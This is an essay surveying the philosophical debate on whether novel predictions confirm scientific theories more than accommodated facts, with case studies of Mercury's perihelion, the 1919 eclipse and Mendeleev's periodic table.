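# Novel predictions as a sign of a scientific theory's future success

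## What is the difference between predicting a fact and accommodating it?

Philosophers of science say that a theory predicts a fact when a scientist arrives at the theory without using the fact and then finds that the theory gets it right. If she instead shapes the theory to fit the fact, they say that the theory accommodates it. Many people, including scientists, find prediction more impressive, and philosophers have argued at least since the nineteenth century about whether they should. The answer matters partly because it affects how far to rely on a theory for facts that nobody has checked yet.

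In *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, Douglas and Magnus (2013) imagine three scientists, called here the predictor, the accommodator and the pretender. The predictor derives a new result from her theory, then runs the experiment and observes that result. The accommodator already has some results and alters her theory until it fits them. The pretender gathers her results in secret, fits her theory to them, and then publicly predicts that the same results will occur, which they do.

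The pretender seems to have cheated. The philosopher Michael Gardner, writing in 1982, put this sort of lie on a par with fabricating experimental results. But what exactly has she lied about? Her data are real and her theory really does fit them. She has misled her colleagues only about the order in which she did things, and it is hard to see why the order should bear on her results unless a prediction supports a theory more than an accommodation does. If it does, she has claimed support that she hasn't got. That is the natural explanation, according to Douglas and Magnus. Accommodationists, who see no difference in support between the three cases, have to reply that she lied about something incidental. (They can add that a lie may cause outrage because the audience thinks the matter important, whether or not it is. So the sense of having caught a cheat is good evidence of what people believe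 about prediction, and much poorer evidence that they are right.)

Several sciences now use preregistration, in which researchers put their hypothesis and planned analysis on public record before they collect data. This makes it harder to pass off an accommodated fact as a predicted one, though a determined researcher could still collect the data first and register afterwards. Choi argues in *Preregistration and Predictivism* that the superiority of prediction justifies the practice.

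### Theories, evidence and Bayes' theorem

In this debate, a theory is a general set of claims about laws, causes or unseen entities that explains more than one kind of phenomenon and lets scientists work out what to expect. A theory almost never yields a testable result on its own. To calculate a planet's position from Newton's law of gravitation, an astronomer must add which bodies are pulling on the planet, how massive they are and where everything was at the start. These additions are called auxiliary hypotheses. Some are so trivial that nobody lists them, such as Douglas and Magnus's example of the assumption that the day of the week makes no difference to a physics experiment.

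Scientists often accommodate a fact by changing a theory's auxiliary assumptions rather than its central claim. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston had to explain why some substances gain weight when they burn. Some proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. This accounted for the weight gain and preserved the central claim, but Barnes reports in *The Paradox of Predictivism* (2008) that many scientists found the move very unconvincing, including some who supported the theory.

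According to Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, a hypothesis accommodates data if it fits them and someone designed it to, and predicts them if it fits without anyone having designed it to. "Fits" is deliberately loose because many hypotheses are statistical and give a result only some probability, so requiring logical entailment would exclude them. Entailment is also easy to get, since any claim entails any other once one adds the right premises.

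In this sense, a theory can predict a fact that was already known, as long as the fact was not used to construct the theory. Astronomers knew about the slow turning of Mercury's orbit well before Einstein, but he seems not to have used it in constructing general relativity, so his theory predicted it. In an older usage, a theory predicts only facts that nobody knew when it appeared. Philosophers have also proposed several other definitions of novelty.

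Evidence confirms a theory when it makes the theory more probable than it was: in symbols, P(T | E) > P(T), where P(T | E) is the probability of theory T given evidence E. This is weaker than the everyday word. A theory that climbs from one chance in a thousand to one in a hundred has gained confirmation and is still almost certainly false. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the climb:

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E)

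The probability of a theory given the evidence is the probability that the evidence would turn up if the theory were true, multiplied by the probability that the theory had beforehand, and divided by the probability that the evidence would turn up whether or not the theory is true.

Both sides of the argument about prediction can accept that surprising evidence counts for more. Suppose that one in ten theories is true, that a true theory passes a certain test nine times in ten, and that a false one passes one time in ten. Of 100 theories, 10 are true and 9 of those pass, while 90 are false and 9 of those pass. Half of the 18 theories that pass are true, so passing raises a theory's probability from 0.1 to 0.5. If false theories instead passed six times in ten, because everyone expected the result anyway, passing would raise the probability only to about 0.14.

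What the theorem has no place for is the order of events. The predictor and the accommodator may hold the very same theory and point to the very same evidence, and then P(E | T) is one number for both of them. To get a difference, one has to feed in a further piece of information. Let O stand for the claim that the theorist used E in constructing T. The view that prediction confirms more strongly, which got the name "predictivism" from Maher, in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988), then comes to this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets it out:

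P(T | E and not O) > P(T | E and O)

Stated this plainly, the claim looks odd, because O is a fact about somebody's biography. This is the paradox in the title of Barnes's book. Examples make predictivism seem too obvious to question, yet it requires scientists to find out what a theorist knew and intended before they can judge her theory. Journals often leave this information out, and historians may find it in an archive long after everyone has decided which theory to believe.

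### Whewell against Mill

The dispute grew out of an older one about speculation. In 1749 the English physician David Hartley explained sleep, memory, taste, paralysis and much else by vibrations in a subtle fluid that fills the nerves. Nobody had observed the fluid, but Hartley defended it by pointing to how many things it explained. According to Barnes, his critics answered that Descartes's physics and Ptolemy's astronomy would also explain all the known facts if suitably adjusted.

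William Whewell, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, wanted to allow hypotheses about unseen things without having to accept Hartley's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* lists his tests for a theory: it should predict phenomena not yet observed, explain facts of a different kind from those that suggested it ("consilience"), and take in new facts without patching. He valued successful predictions above any explanation of known facts, because he thought such success was to be expected if the theory was true and "quite unaccountable" if it was not. In 1846 astronomers used Newton's theory to work out where an unseen planet must be, and found Neptune there. Whewell thought this would be a miracle if Newton's theory were false.

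John Stuart Mill disagreed. In his 1843 treatise on logic, he wrote that such predictions are good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar", and that it was strange to find scientific thinkers making much of them. His example was the wave theory of light, which treated light as a vibration in an elastic fluid, the ether. The theory predicted that two rays could meet and produce darkness, and experiment confirmed it. Mill argued that light already agreed with the laws of such vibrations in enough respects to make the theory plausible, so one more agreement was no great surprise. Anyone who took the theory seriously had already granted that light obeys some of the same laws as an elastic fluid, and twenty more agreements would show only that, not that the fluid exists.

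In *Of induction* (1849), Whewell compared prediction to reading a partly covered inscription. If someone copies out a long row of letters and correctly guesses the last half-dozen, which are covered, he argued, that person must have understood the text. Mill replied that a reader who has found a sensible meaning in nearly all of a long inscription has ruled out chance before guessing anything. He added that even a mistaken reading that fits every visible letter would probably fit the last few, as it would if the writer had deliberately given the text a double meaning.

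Neither Whewell nor Mill thinks the wave theory's success is luck, but they disagree about whether a correct prediction or a good fit to many known facts rules luck out. Mill expects the theory to keep making correct predictions, because if the laws of light and of waves really do overlap, there is no reason for the overlap to stop at the facts known so far. But he denies that this makes the ether real. Physicists have since dropped the ether and kept the waves, which counts in his favor.

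Where Mill looks weaker is against Hartley. A theory whose author patches it at every new fact will also fit nearly everything, and a fit of that kind is no sign of shared laws. Mill's reader has to take the inscription as he finds it; he isn't allowed to invent a new letter whenever he gets stuck. (John Maynard Keynes later took Mill's side for a reason of his own, that hypotheses proposed in advance usually have better grounds to begin with.)

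### Better in itself, or a sign of something better?

Predictivists disagree about why prediction is better than accommodation. Strong predictivists say that a predicted fact supports a theory more than an accommodated one does, even when the two cases are alike in every other respect. Weak predictivists say that prediction is a sign of some other good feature of the theory, much as a rash is a sign of measles. The two views differ about what happens once a scientist can inspect that feature directly. Weak predictivists say that it then no longer matters whether the fact was predicted, just as a doctor who has the blood test no longer needs the rash to diagnose measles. Strong predictivists say that the predicted fact still gives more support.

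Most present-day defenders of predictivism hold a weak version of it. Dellsén objects that the strong view gives a rather mysterious weight to how a hypothesis came into existence, which no current theory of justification provides for. Defenders of the weak view need to explain what prediction is a sign of, and they have offered several answers, including a reliable method of finding theories and a theory whose claims form a coherent whole. Douglas and Magnus think it is a mistake to pick one, because prediction is a useful sign of several things. They argue that scientists can seldom check those things directly, since a theory under development is only partly worked out and people disagree far more about its simplicity or explanatory power than about whether a prediction came true. If they are right, the large theoretical difference between strong and weak predictivism matters fairly little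 in scientific practice.

Accommodation also has an advantage, according to Dellsén. A scientist with a prediction on record has a motive to adjust the data to fit it, whereas one who is still looking for a theory can change the theory instead. So, other things being equal, we should trust accommodated data slightly more. He doesn't think this cancels the advantages of prediction.

Predictivists also disagree about how often prediction is better than accommodation. Global predictivists say it always is, and local predictivists say it is only in certain cases. The global claim is hard to defend. In an example from *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004), a woman named Marsha measures her desk with a tape measure, reads almost exactly 150 centimetres, and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She based her hypothesis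 on the reading, and that doesn't make it any less credible. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a poor method only when the scientist fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting the accidental errors in the data along with the real pattern. Their view is both weak and local. Weak views tend to be local because they treat a correct prediction as a sign of something else, such as a reliable method, and signs can fail. For example, if we already know that a theorist drew her hypothesis out of a hat, a correct prediction is no evidence that her method is reliable.

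### What a novel success might show

Barnes opens his book with someone who has inherited a small fortune and has to choose between two financial advisers. Both can explain in detail why various investments rose and fell over the past five years. One gave his explanation before the five years began, and the other gave hers afterwards. Many people would choose the adviser who made the predictions.

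His success might show that his theory of the market is true or, more modestly, that it has better support than it would have if he had explained the same price changes only after they happened. It might also show that he will go on being right. The heir wants to know whose advice will be good for the next five years, and has no particular interest in the truth about markets. The question to answer about scientific theories is likewise whether one with novel successes will go on getting new facts right.

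A theory's truth and support are relevant to that question but don't settle it. A true theory gives correct results if its auxiliary hypotheses are also correct, but a bad auxiliary can make the results wrong. Newton's theory of gravitation is strictly false, yet engineers still use it to steer spacecraft. Philosophers who disagree about whether science reveals an unobservable world can therefore agree about reliability. Douglas and Magnus say that past novel success gives "a modest inductive assurance" of future success, and one can accept this without believing in the theory's unobservable entities.

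With the earlier numbers, a theory's probability of further success can differ from its probability of being true. Before any test, a theory of that kind had a probability of 0.18 of passing a second, equally hard test. Once it has passed the first, its probability of being true is 0.5. If the false theories that passed are no more likely to pass again than other false theories, the probability of passing the second test is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5. But Mill gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Some false theories pass because they share laws with the true one, and those will tend to pass again. If a false theory that has passed once has a probability of 0.6 of passing again, the probability of another success is 0.75, though the probability that the theory is true is still 0.5.

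So far the arithmetic treats the predictor and the accommodator alike, since both of their theories fit the first result. The heir's problem is a choice between two advisers. For a further fact F that nobody has yet checked, what she needs to know is whether

P(F | E and not O) > P(F | E and O)

and whether the gap is big enough to choose an adviser by.

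## What counts as novel?

The heir's comparison depends on O, the claim that the theorist used the evidence in constructing the theory. Philosophers came to that way of drawing the line fairly late. Karl Popper, who made testability the mark of a scientific theory, cared about risk: passing a test counts for something only if scientists would have expected a different result without the theory. Einstein's theory of relativity took such risks. Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis did not, in Popper's view, because their followers could explain any event once it had happened. This makes novelty a matter of timing. A fact is temporally novel for a theory if nobody knew it, or people positively expected the opposite, when the theory appeared. (Popper did not think that a successful prediction makes a theory more probable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He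 thought that no evidence could do that, and that scientists should only "tentatively accept" the theories that survive.)

### Research programmes and a stubborn planet

Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's approach, thought that philosophers should judge whole series of theories, which he called research programmes, instead of single theories. Scientists working in a programme keep a "hard core" of claims unchanged and adjust a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses when observations contradict their predictions. For Newtonian astronomers, the laws of motion and gravitation were the core, and the list of bodies in the solar system was part of the belt. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, they kept the laws and proposed another planet, Neptune, which astronomers then found. Lakatos called a programme theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some unexpected fact,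 and empirically progressive if such predictions come true. A programme degenerates when its defenders only adjust it to fit facts that others have found.

Mercury gave the Newtonians a chance to repeat their success with Neptune. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, shifts slightly with every orbit, mostly because other planets pull on the planet. By 1859 Urbain Le Verrier, who had helped to locate Neptune, had worked out that the perihelion shifts faster than the known planets can explain (Whitmore, 2026, *The Mercury Puzzle*). The excess is about 43 arcseconds per century, where an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree. That alone would move the perihelion once round the Sun in about three million years.

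Lakatos used Mercury as an example in his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. Mercury's motion contradicts the combination of Newton's theory, the known starting conditions, and the assumption that nothing else is affecting the planet. Astronomers can always give up the last assumption. Le Verrier did so by proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan. Finding it would have been a novel success, but nobody did. In 1906 the astronomer Hugo von Seeliger suggested that matter spread thinly near the Sun was responsible, and cited the zodiacal light, a faint glow in the sky, as evidence. Most astronomers accepted this, but the glow was already known, and they could adjust the amount of matter to fit new measurements.

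Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the excess without any such adjustment. His formula for the extra advance in each orbit, as an angle in radians, is

6πGM / (a(1 − e²)c²)

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, a half the length of the orbit, e a measure of how far the orbit departs from a circle, and c the speed of light. Astronomers and physicists had values for all of these already. When Einstein put them in, in November 1915, he got 43 arcseconds per century. The best measurement at the time was about 41, and *Einstein’s perihelion formula and its generalization* (2025) gives about 43 for the modern one.

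Under the temporal definition, this success does not count in the theory's favor, because astronomers had known of the excess for more than fifty years. Some physicists still use "prediction" this way. Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, write that it is not, to be precise, a prediction of general relativity. That is a fair point about the word, but it is hard to believe as a rule about evidence, since the formula would be no better a guide to the planets if astronomers had not measured Mercury carefully until 1920.

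Lakatos tried to soften the rule by also counting old facts that a programme explains in a new way. The philosopher Elie Zahar objected in 1973 that nearly every old fact would then count. As Carrier (1988) sets out the argument in *On Novel Facts*, a new theory changes the connections between its concepts and the world, so almost any familiar fact it covers gets a "new" explanation.

### Did Einstein use Mercury?

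Zahar proposed that a fact is novel for a hypothesis if it was not part of the "problem-situation" that governed the hypothesis's construction. He thought the advance of Mercury's perihelion was novel for general relativity because Einstein had not been trying to explain it.

Einstein had been trying to explain Mercury's orbit, however. In a chapter of Ternullo and Antonelli's *Artificial Minds, Realism and Evidence in Science* (2025), the philosopher Vincenzo Fano describes his attempts. Einstein told his friend Conrad Habicht in 1907 that he was working on Mercury. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated its orbit from an early version of the theory and got the wrong answer, 18 arcseconds according to the University of Seville's *Einstein and the perihelion of Mercury*. The new equations worked two years later, and the result gave him heart palpitations.

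So Mercury fails Zahar's definition, although it was Zahar's own example. Michael Gardner resolved this in 1982 by separating two ideas that Zahar had combined. A fact is problem-novel if explaining it was not among the theorist's aims. It is use-novel if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it. Mercury can therefore be use-novel even if the theorist wanted to explain it, as long as she had no way of adjusting the theory to fit.

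Whether Mercury's orbit is use-novel for general relativity depends on how Einstein used it. Fano distinguishes between adjusting a theory until it yields a fact and building it on other grounds but refusing to accept it until it yields the fact. Einstein mostly did the latter. He worked from general principles, such as the local equivalence of gravity and acceleration, and checked the theory against Mercury's orbit. He later remembered the early version's failure to account for the orbit in 1913 as one reason he abandoned it.

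A checkpoint can still mislead, though, because a theorist who tries enough theories will eventually find one that passes. Fano imagines a procedure that draws one of 100 lines at random, only one of which crosses a particular small square. One draw has a 1% chance of hitting the square, but 50 independent draws have about a 40% chance of hitting it at least once. Einstein had only a handful of versions to try, and five draws have about a 5% chance. On these made-up odds, selection explains very little of his success.

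Fano also finds one way that Mercury shaped the theory. Einstein had assumed that space must be flat where gravity is weak, and calculating Mercury's orbit showed him that it need not be. Fano still concludes that the case is substantially one of use-novelty, which seems right, since that discovery gave Einstein no reason to aim for the observed figure of 43 arcseconds per century.

Most scientists left fewer records than Einstein, whose letters and a manuscript survive, and use-novelty is often much harder to establish than a date. Carrier gives the example of Antoine Lavoisier, whose oxygen theory replaced phlogiston. Historians have variously traced the theory to an article on sulphur and phosphorus, the disappearance of diamonds under strong heat, the fizzing of gas out of heated metal compounds, a general theory of gases, the nature of acids, or the gain in weight of burned metals. If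 Lavoisier started from the fizzing, the weight gain can support his theory but the fizzing can't. The reverse holds if he started from the weight gain. It would be strange if chemists couldn't say what the evidence for oxygen is until historians settled this dispute.

Gardner's own solution was to count a fact as novel only if the theorist didn't know it, since a theorist who knows a fact may use it without noticing. Carrier replies that historians can't establish what a theorist knew any more easily than how she reasoned. The rule also excludes Mercury again, and it has the odd result that, of two people who propose the same theory on the same evidence, the more ignorant one deserves more credit.

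### Two scientists, one theory

Alan Musgrave, another philosopher in Lakatos's circle, raised a deeper difficulty in 1974. Suppose a second physicist had reached Einstein's equations in 1915 by altering one formula after another until the result matched Mercury's orbit. If use-novelty is what counts, Mercury's orbit supports the theory when Einstein proposes it but not when she does. Yet their equations are the same, so both physicists would predict the same position for Venus in ten years.

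Ioannis Votsis raises a similar objection. One scientist derives a known fact X from a theory together with another known fact Y, and a second scientist derives Y from the same theory together with X. If the history of the derivation matters, the two disagree about which fact supports the theory, though neither has made a mistake. Votsis concludes that such accidents of history should not affect confirmation (reported in Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz 2014, *Introduction*).

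The puzzle is a smaller problem for weak predictivism than it seems. Somebody who has heard only of the second physicist has reason to worry that she forced her equations to fit the data. Learning that Einstein reached the same equations from general principles removes that worry for her theory as well as his. Both histories are evidence about how easily the theory could have failed to fit the data, so someone who knows both should reach the same verdict on her theory and his.

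Musgrave proposed a comparative definition that does not depend on what the theorist knew or intended. A fact is novel for a theory if the best rival theory does not lead scientists to expect it. Newton's theory with the known planets does not predict the 43 arcseconds, so Mercury's motion is novel for Einstein's theory.

John Worrall objected that this rewards haste. Suppose two rival theories both fail to explain some fact, and the defenders of one simply add the fact to their theory as an extra assumption. They get the credit for explaining it first, and the other side can no longer earn any from it. Carrier accepts the objection and adds the requirement that the hypothesis also explain at least one other, independent fact that the rival cannot. He counts a regular relation between two measurable quantities as a single fact, so repeating an experiment on another mountain does not add a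 second. General relativity meets this requirement because it also explains the bending of starlight by the Sun. When James Clerk Maxwell changed his model of atoms to explain how the viscosity of a gas depends on temperature, the change explained nothing else, so Carrier classes it as ad hoc.

The comparative definition also requires choosing a rival theory. Mercury's orbit counts as a novel prediction of Einstein's theory if the rival is Newton's theory with only the known planets, but not if the rival also includes Seeliger's matter near the Sun, which most astronomers believed in.

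### Used or needed?

Worrall answered the two-scientists puzzle by asking whether the theorist needed the fact. On this view, a fact is novel if someone could reasonably have arrived at the theory without using it, whether or not anyone did. Einstein's reasoning shows that one can arrive at general relativity without using Mercury's orbit, so the orbit supports the theory for the second physicist too. Worrall connects this with free parameters, because a scientist who has to use data to set a quantity the theory leaves open does need those data.

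Outside such cases, it can be hard to tell which facts were needed to build a theory. Carrier complains that the criterion works for facts that were unknown at the time, and so could not have been needed, and for measurements that were needed to fix a parameter, but is little help with other known facts.

Vincenzo Crupi, in another chapter of Ternullo and Antonelli's volume, gives a purely logical version. A fact F strongly confirms a theory T if F follows from T together with some other observed facts E, F does not follow from T alone, and E and F are logically independent, meaning that neither follows from the other. Mercury's extra advance meets these conditions because it follows from general relativity together with other facts about the solar system.

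Crupi's main example is retrograde motion: seen from the Earth, each planet sometimes stops and moves backwards for a while. Copernicus wanted to explain this, so it was not problem-novel for him. But if the Earth and the planets all go round the Sun, every planet must appear to move backwards when it overtakes the Earth or the Earth overtakes it. The central claims of Ptolemy's older system, that the Earth is at rest and the planets circle it, do not require this, so his followers had to add suitable smaller circles, called epicycles. Retrograde motion therefore strongly supports Copernicus's theory, in Crupi's sense, but not Ptolemy's.

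This result depends on comparing only the central claims. Crupi grants that if one fills in all the details of both systems, each yields the retrograde motion by itself, and the motion then strongly confirms neither. This replaces the argument about what a scientist needed with one about which of her claims are central. That seems an improvement, because scientists can settle it by looking at the theory, though they may still disagree.

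### Leplin's conditions and Alai's

Philosophers who use novel success to argue that theories are true have asked for more. In a 1997 book, Jarrett Leplin gave two conditions that are together enough to make a result novel for a theory. The independence condition is that the reasoning that led to the theory does not need the result, even in a loose qualitative form, to reach the theory's basic claims. The uniqueness condition is that no other theory gives a viable reason to expect the result when the theory first explains it.

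Leplin added the uniqueness condition because two incompatible theories can't both be true. If both explain the same result, at least one of them succeeded by chance, and if chance can account for one success, it can account for the other.

Richard Healey objected that the independence condition may exclude every result. A premise of the form "either P or the result occurs" is weaker than P, so the weakest sufficient premises may always include a reference to the result. Husain Sarkar and James Ladyman objected to the uniqueness condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. A rival that explains the result a year later threatens the theory's claim to truth just as much as one that was there at the start, but the condition favors whichever theory came first. This makes novelty depend on dates again, which Leplin had tried to keep out of the definition.

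The most developed alternative is "functional novelty", from Alai (2013), *Novel Predictions and the No Miracle Argument*. A functionally novel fact meets three conditions. The theorist must not have needed it to build the theory or to choose its auxiliary assumptions. It must have been improbable beforehand. And it must be unlike the facts she did need, so that she could not have reached it from them by ordinary generalization, without the theory's unobservable mechanisms. If a theory was fitted to sightings of Mars, a future sighting of Mars is not functionally novel. Functional novelty comes in degrees because improbability and unlikeness do.

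Mercury meets the first part and, since Einstein worked from general principles and not from planetary data, the third. The second is harder to apply because astronomers were sure of the excess by 1915, and a fact that everyone is sure of isn't improbable. Fano therefore treats the match as improbable, rather than the fact, since equations built without the number 43 were very unlikely to produce it. He admits that this is a little too simple, because available evidence partly guides every calculation in physics. But it explains why the rigidity of Einstein's formula is a merit. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys thought it a fault in 1916. He argued that if astronomers later traced 10 of the 43 arcseconds to some other cause, general relativity would still contribute 43, making the total 53, whereas anyone who believed in Seeliger's matter could just assume less of it. He was right about that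 difference, but the freedom to adjust the amount of matter is why Seeliger's success was such weak evidence.

Schindler (2018), in *Novel Success and Predictivism*, rejects temporal novelty, use-novelty, comparative novelty and the version based on free parameters as grounds for preferring prediction. Barnes would ignore how a theory was constructed and look instead at the evidence on which a scientist endorsed it. Hudson (2007), in *What's really at issue with novel predictions?*, goes against the trend by defending a predictivism in which history matters.

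### Three facts compared

The table applies the definitions to Mercury's orbit, the bending of starlight and retrograde motion. According to *Einstein’s Attitude Towards Experiments*, general relativity predicted that light passing the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice what Einstein had predicted in 1911. Astronomers first measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919.

| Definition of a novel fact | Mercury's orbit, for general relativity | Bending of starlight, for general relativity | Retrograde motion, for Copernicus |
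|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal: nobody knew it | No | Yes | No |
| Problem-novel: the theorist was not trying to explain it | No | Yes | No |
| Use-novel: the theorist did not build the theory to fit it | Yes, for the most part | Yes | Disputed |
| Comparative: the best rival does not give it | Yes, unless the rival includes Seeliger's matter | Yes, for the full amount | No, since Ptolemy's full system gives it |
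| Not needed to reach the theory | Yes | Yes | Yes, if only the central claims count |
| Leplin's independence and uniqueness | Doubtful, because of Seeliger | Yes, for the full amount | No |
| Functional: not needed, improbable, unlike the facts needed | Yes, if the match is what was improbable | Yes | Weakly, since it resembles other planetary data |

Someone who wants to know whether a theory will go on succeeding can ignore several of these rows. The date of a discovery and the hopes of a theorist have no effect on what the theory implies about the next experiment. A date is still useful as cheap evidence of something else, because a theorist can hardly have fitted her theory to a result that nobody had. (She can do so occasionally: Carrier mentions the case of a theorist who adjusts a theory to give an effect that a rival has predicted and nobody has yet looked for.)

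The comparative definition helps us choose between two theories, but beating a poor rival is weak evidence that a theory will do well later. Leplin's uniqueness condition matters more for judging whether a theory is true than whether it will keep making correct predictions. If two incompatible theories both give the right result, at most one is true, but both may keep giving right results wherever they agree.

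Use-novelty and Worrall's question about need are better candidates, since both bear on whether the theorist could have forced the fit, and a forced fit gives no reason to expect another success. Alai's requirement of unlikeness adds a test of whether the theory can handle new kinds of fact. A theory that correctly predicts one more planetary position shows that it can handle planetary positions. General relativity correctly predicted the bending of starlight, a kind of fact that nobody had used to build it. Many of the facts that scientists will later want a theory to predict are also of kinds that nobody has used yet.

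## Do scientists give novel predictions more weight?

Predictivists and their opponents both appeal to what scientists do. Predictivism describes an ideal that nobody follows if physicists and chemists treat a successful prediction like any other fact that fits. If such successes regularly impress them more, that needs an explanation. The historian Stephen Brush, who worked on this for years, asked in *Dynamics of Theory Change* (1994) whether scientists judging a theory give more weight to its successful novel predictions, other things being equal.

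Most of the historical evidence concerns prediction in the older, temporal sense, which means deriving a result before it is known. But Brush (2010) reports in *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution* that physicists say a theory "predicts" whatever follows from it, known or not, so they list Mercury's orbit among the predictions of general relativity. He suggests "predict in advance" for the older sense.

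### A bright spot in a shadow

In 1818 Augustin-Jean Fresnel devised a wave theory of light and entered it for a prize of the French Academy. One of the judges, Siméon Poisson, worked out a consequence that Fresnel had missed. If light from a small hole shines on an opaque disc, there should be a bright spot in the middle of the disc's shadow, because waves passing the rim all travel the same distance to that point, so they arrive in step and reinforce one another. This looked absurd, but François Arago, another judge, tried the experiment and found the spot. He also confirmed a related prediction, of a dark spot in the middle of the light that comes through a round hole.

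Even in this case, which seems as favorable to predictivism as any, Worrall found no sign in the judges' long report that they gave the spot more weight than Fresnel's explanation of the light and dark fringes beside the shadow of a straight edge. People had known about those fringes for decades, and supporters of the rival theory, that light is a stream of particles, had long struggled to explain them.

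Schindler (2014), in *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table*, finds this convincing and adds that the judges, if anything, stressed the old fringes more than the new spot. That is awkward for Worrall too, because he holds that a known fact counts as much as a new one if the theorist did not need it to build the theory, so he should expect the judges to give the fringes and the spot equal weight.

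Hitchcock and Sober explain the judges' indifference by noting that Fresnel's theory left only the wavelength of the light to be set from data. The judges could therefore see that he had not overfitted, without needing a prediction to reassure them. This may well be right, but it makes weak predictivism hard to test against history, because predictivists can explain the judges' indifference this way but would have claimed the case as support if the judges had made much of the spot.

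It is also a single report by a small panel. Douglas and Magnus cite the philosopher Ronald Giere as disagreeing with Worrall about this episode, and they say that scholars have evaluated and re-evaluated the other famous cases too.

### The eclipse of 1919

In the summer of 1914 Erwin Freundlich led a German expedition to the Crimea to photograph stars near the eclipsed Sun and test Einstein's early prediction that the Sun bends passing starlight by 0.87 arcseconds. Germany declared war on Russia three weeks before the eclipse, and the Russians arrested the astronomers. Brush remarks that, with good enough measurements, they would have found twice the predicted angle. Einstein arrived at the doubled figure in November 1915.

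If the First World War had started a month later, the bending of starlight might already have been known, like Mercury's orbit, when general relativity appeared. People might then have had more reason to wonder whether Einstein had deliberately looked for the missing factor of two.

British astronomers made the measurement in May 1919, from Sobral in Brazil and from the island of Principe off West Africa. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two sets of results agreed with Einstein and a third, from Sobral, seemed to contradict him. The astronomers threw out the third set because the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Arthur Eddington, who announced the result that November, was known to be enthusiastic about the theory, and it looked to other astronomers as if he had picked the data that suited him. Robert Trumpler and W. W. Campbell of the Lick Observatory in California answered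 the objection by confirming the figure with observations of a 1922 eclipse in Australia.

The physicist Steven Weinberg, in a passage that opens Deborah Mayo's *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* (1996), says people like predictions because they don't trust theorists, who may adjust a theory to fit known facts. The general problem he sees is that although a theorist making a prediction doesn't know the experimental result, the experimenter knows the prediction. Dellsén's argument for trusting accommodated data slightly more starts from a similar worry.

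The public reaction was enormous. *The Times* of London announced a "Revolution in Science", and physicists who had ignored Einstein's theory had to take it seriously. Many were still unconvinced, and some argued that an extended atmosphere around the Sun might be bending the light, as air and water do. Einstein's supporters replied that an atmosphere dense enough to do this would slow down passing comets, but the Sun's atmosphere doesn't slow them. It took his supporters a few years to refute all such proposals.

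With Mercury, the search for other explanations had already taken place. Astronomers had tried for decades. They could get the right orbit by changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravitation from 2 to something like 2.01, for example, but then the other planets went wrong. According to Brush, this is one reason why the experts thought Mercury's orbit the stronger evidence. Another is that it tested a deeper part of the theory, whereas Newton's physics already gave half of the bending if light consists of particles. (Brush's account is a little too neat, since it leaves out Seeliger's adjustable matter near the Sun.)

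Predictivists tend to overlook an advantage of old facts. When a theory explains a well-known puzzle, everyone knows that its rivals have already had a chance to explain it, whereas nobody else has yet tried to explain a newly discovered fact. This advantage fades as rivals try to explain the new fact too. By 1930, the alternative explanations of the bending of light had also failed.

In *Why was Relativity Accepted?* (1999), Brush concludes that the eclipse mainly got scientists to consider general relativity. He complains that many historians assume that if an experiment looks like good evidence now, it persuaded people at the time. He instead reads what scientists published, including textbooks, and calls these publications a first approximation to what the community thought.

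Brush found very few physicists who say outright that predictions made in advance deserve more credit. One was Arthur Compton, who in 1923 treated X-rays as particles that collide with electrons. His theory implied that the electrons should recoil, and another physicist observed this two months later. Compton argued that he should get more credit for this than Einstein for explaining how light knocks electrons out of metal, since Einstein had invented light particles for that purpose. He said his own theory had predicted something "for which it had not been especially designed". His argument was about use-novelty and had little to do with timing. Compton also seems to have been wrong about the history. Brush points out that Einstein did not invent light particles to explain this effect, and that he predicted a previously unknown equation for it.

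### Mendeleev's missing elements

Brush thought he had found an exception in the periodic table. Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements, 62 of them by 1871, in order of atomic weight and saw that their chemical properties recur at intervals. He left gaps where no known element fitted, and described three of the missing elements in detail. *How Mendeleev issued his predictions* argues that he worked out their properties from those of their neighbours in the table. Chemists found gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886, and each closely resembled his description.

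Maher believes the chemists' reaction is an example of predictivism. In his account, they were sceptical in 1871, but after gallium and scandium were discovered they confidently expected the third predicted element, germanium, to be found. The evidence had grown only from 62 elements to 64. He argues that such a small increase cannot explain their new confidence unless the two predictions impressed them far more than the 62 accommodations had. He adds that the Royal Society gave Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882, before germanium was discovered.

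Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, found that the citation for the medal doesn't mention new elements. The Society praised the "marvellous regularity" among the known ones. It gave the medal jointly to Mendeleev and Lothar Meyer, a German chemist who had published essentially the same table without predicting any elements. Scerri and Worrall also found little early scepticism. Mendeleev's first paper, in 1869, already had question marks at atomic weights 45, 68 and 70, close to the true values for the three elements, and a German translation appeared at once, which was unusual for Russian science.

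Scerri and Worrall also point out that the chemist who discovered gallium, Lecoq de Boisbaudran, had not heard of Mendeleev's prediction. He could just as well have found the metal in 1868, before Mendeleev published his table. They call it "frankly bizarre" to suppose that gallium would then have supported the table much less. This seems decisive against anyone who thinks that dates matter in themselves. A weak predictivist can answer that chemists would then have had to check whether Mendeleev had shaped the table around gallium.

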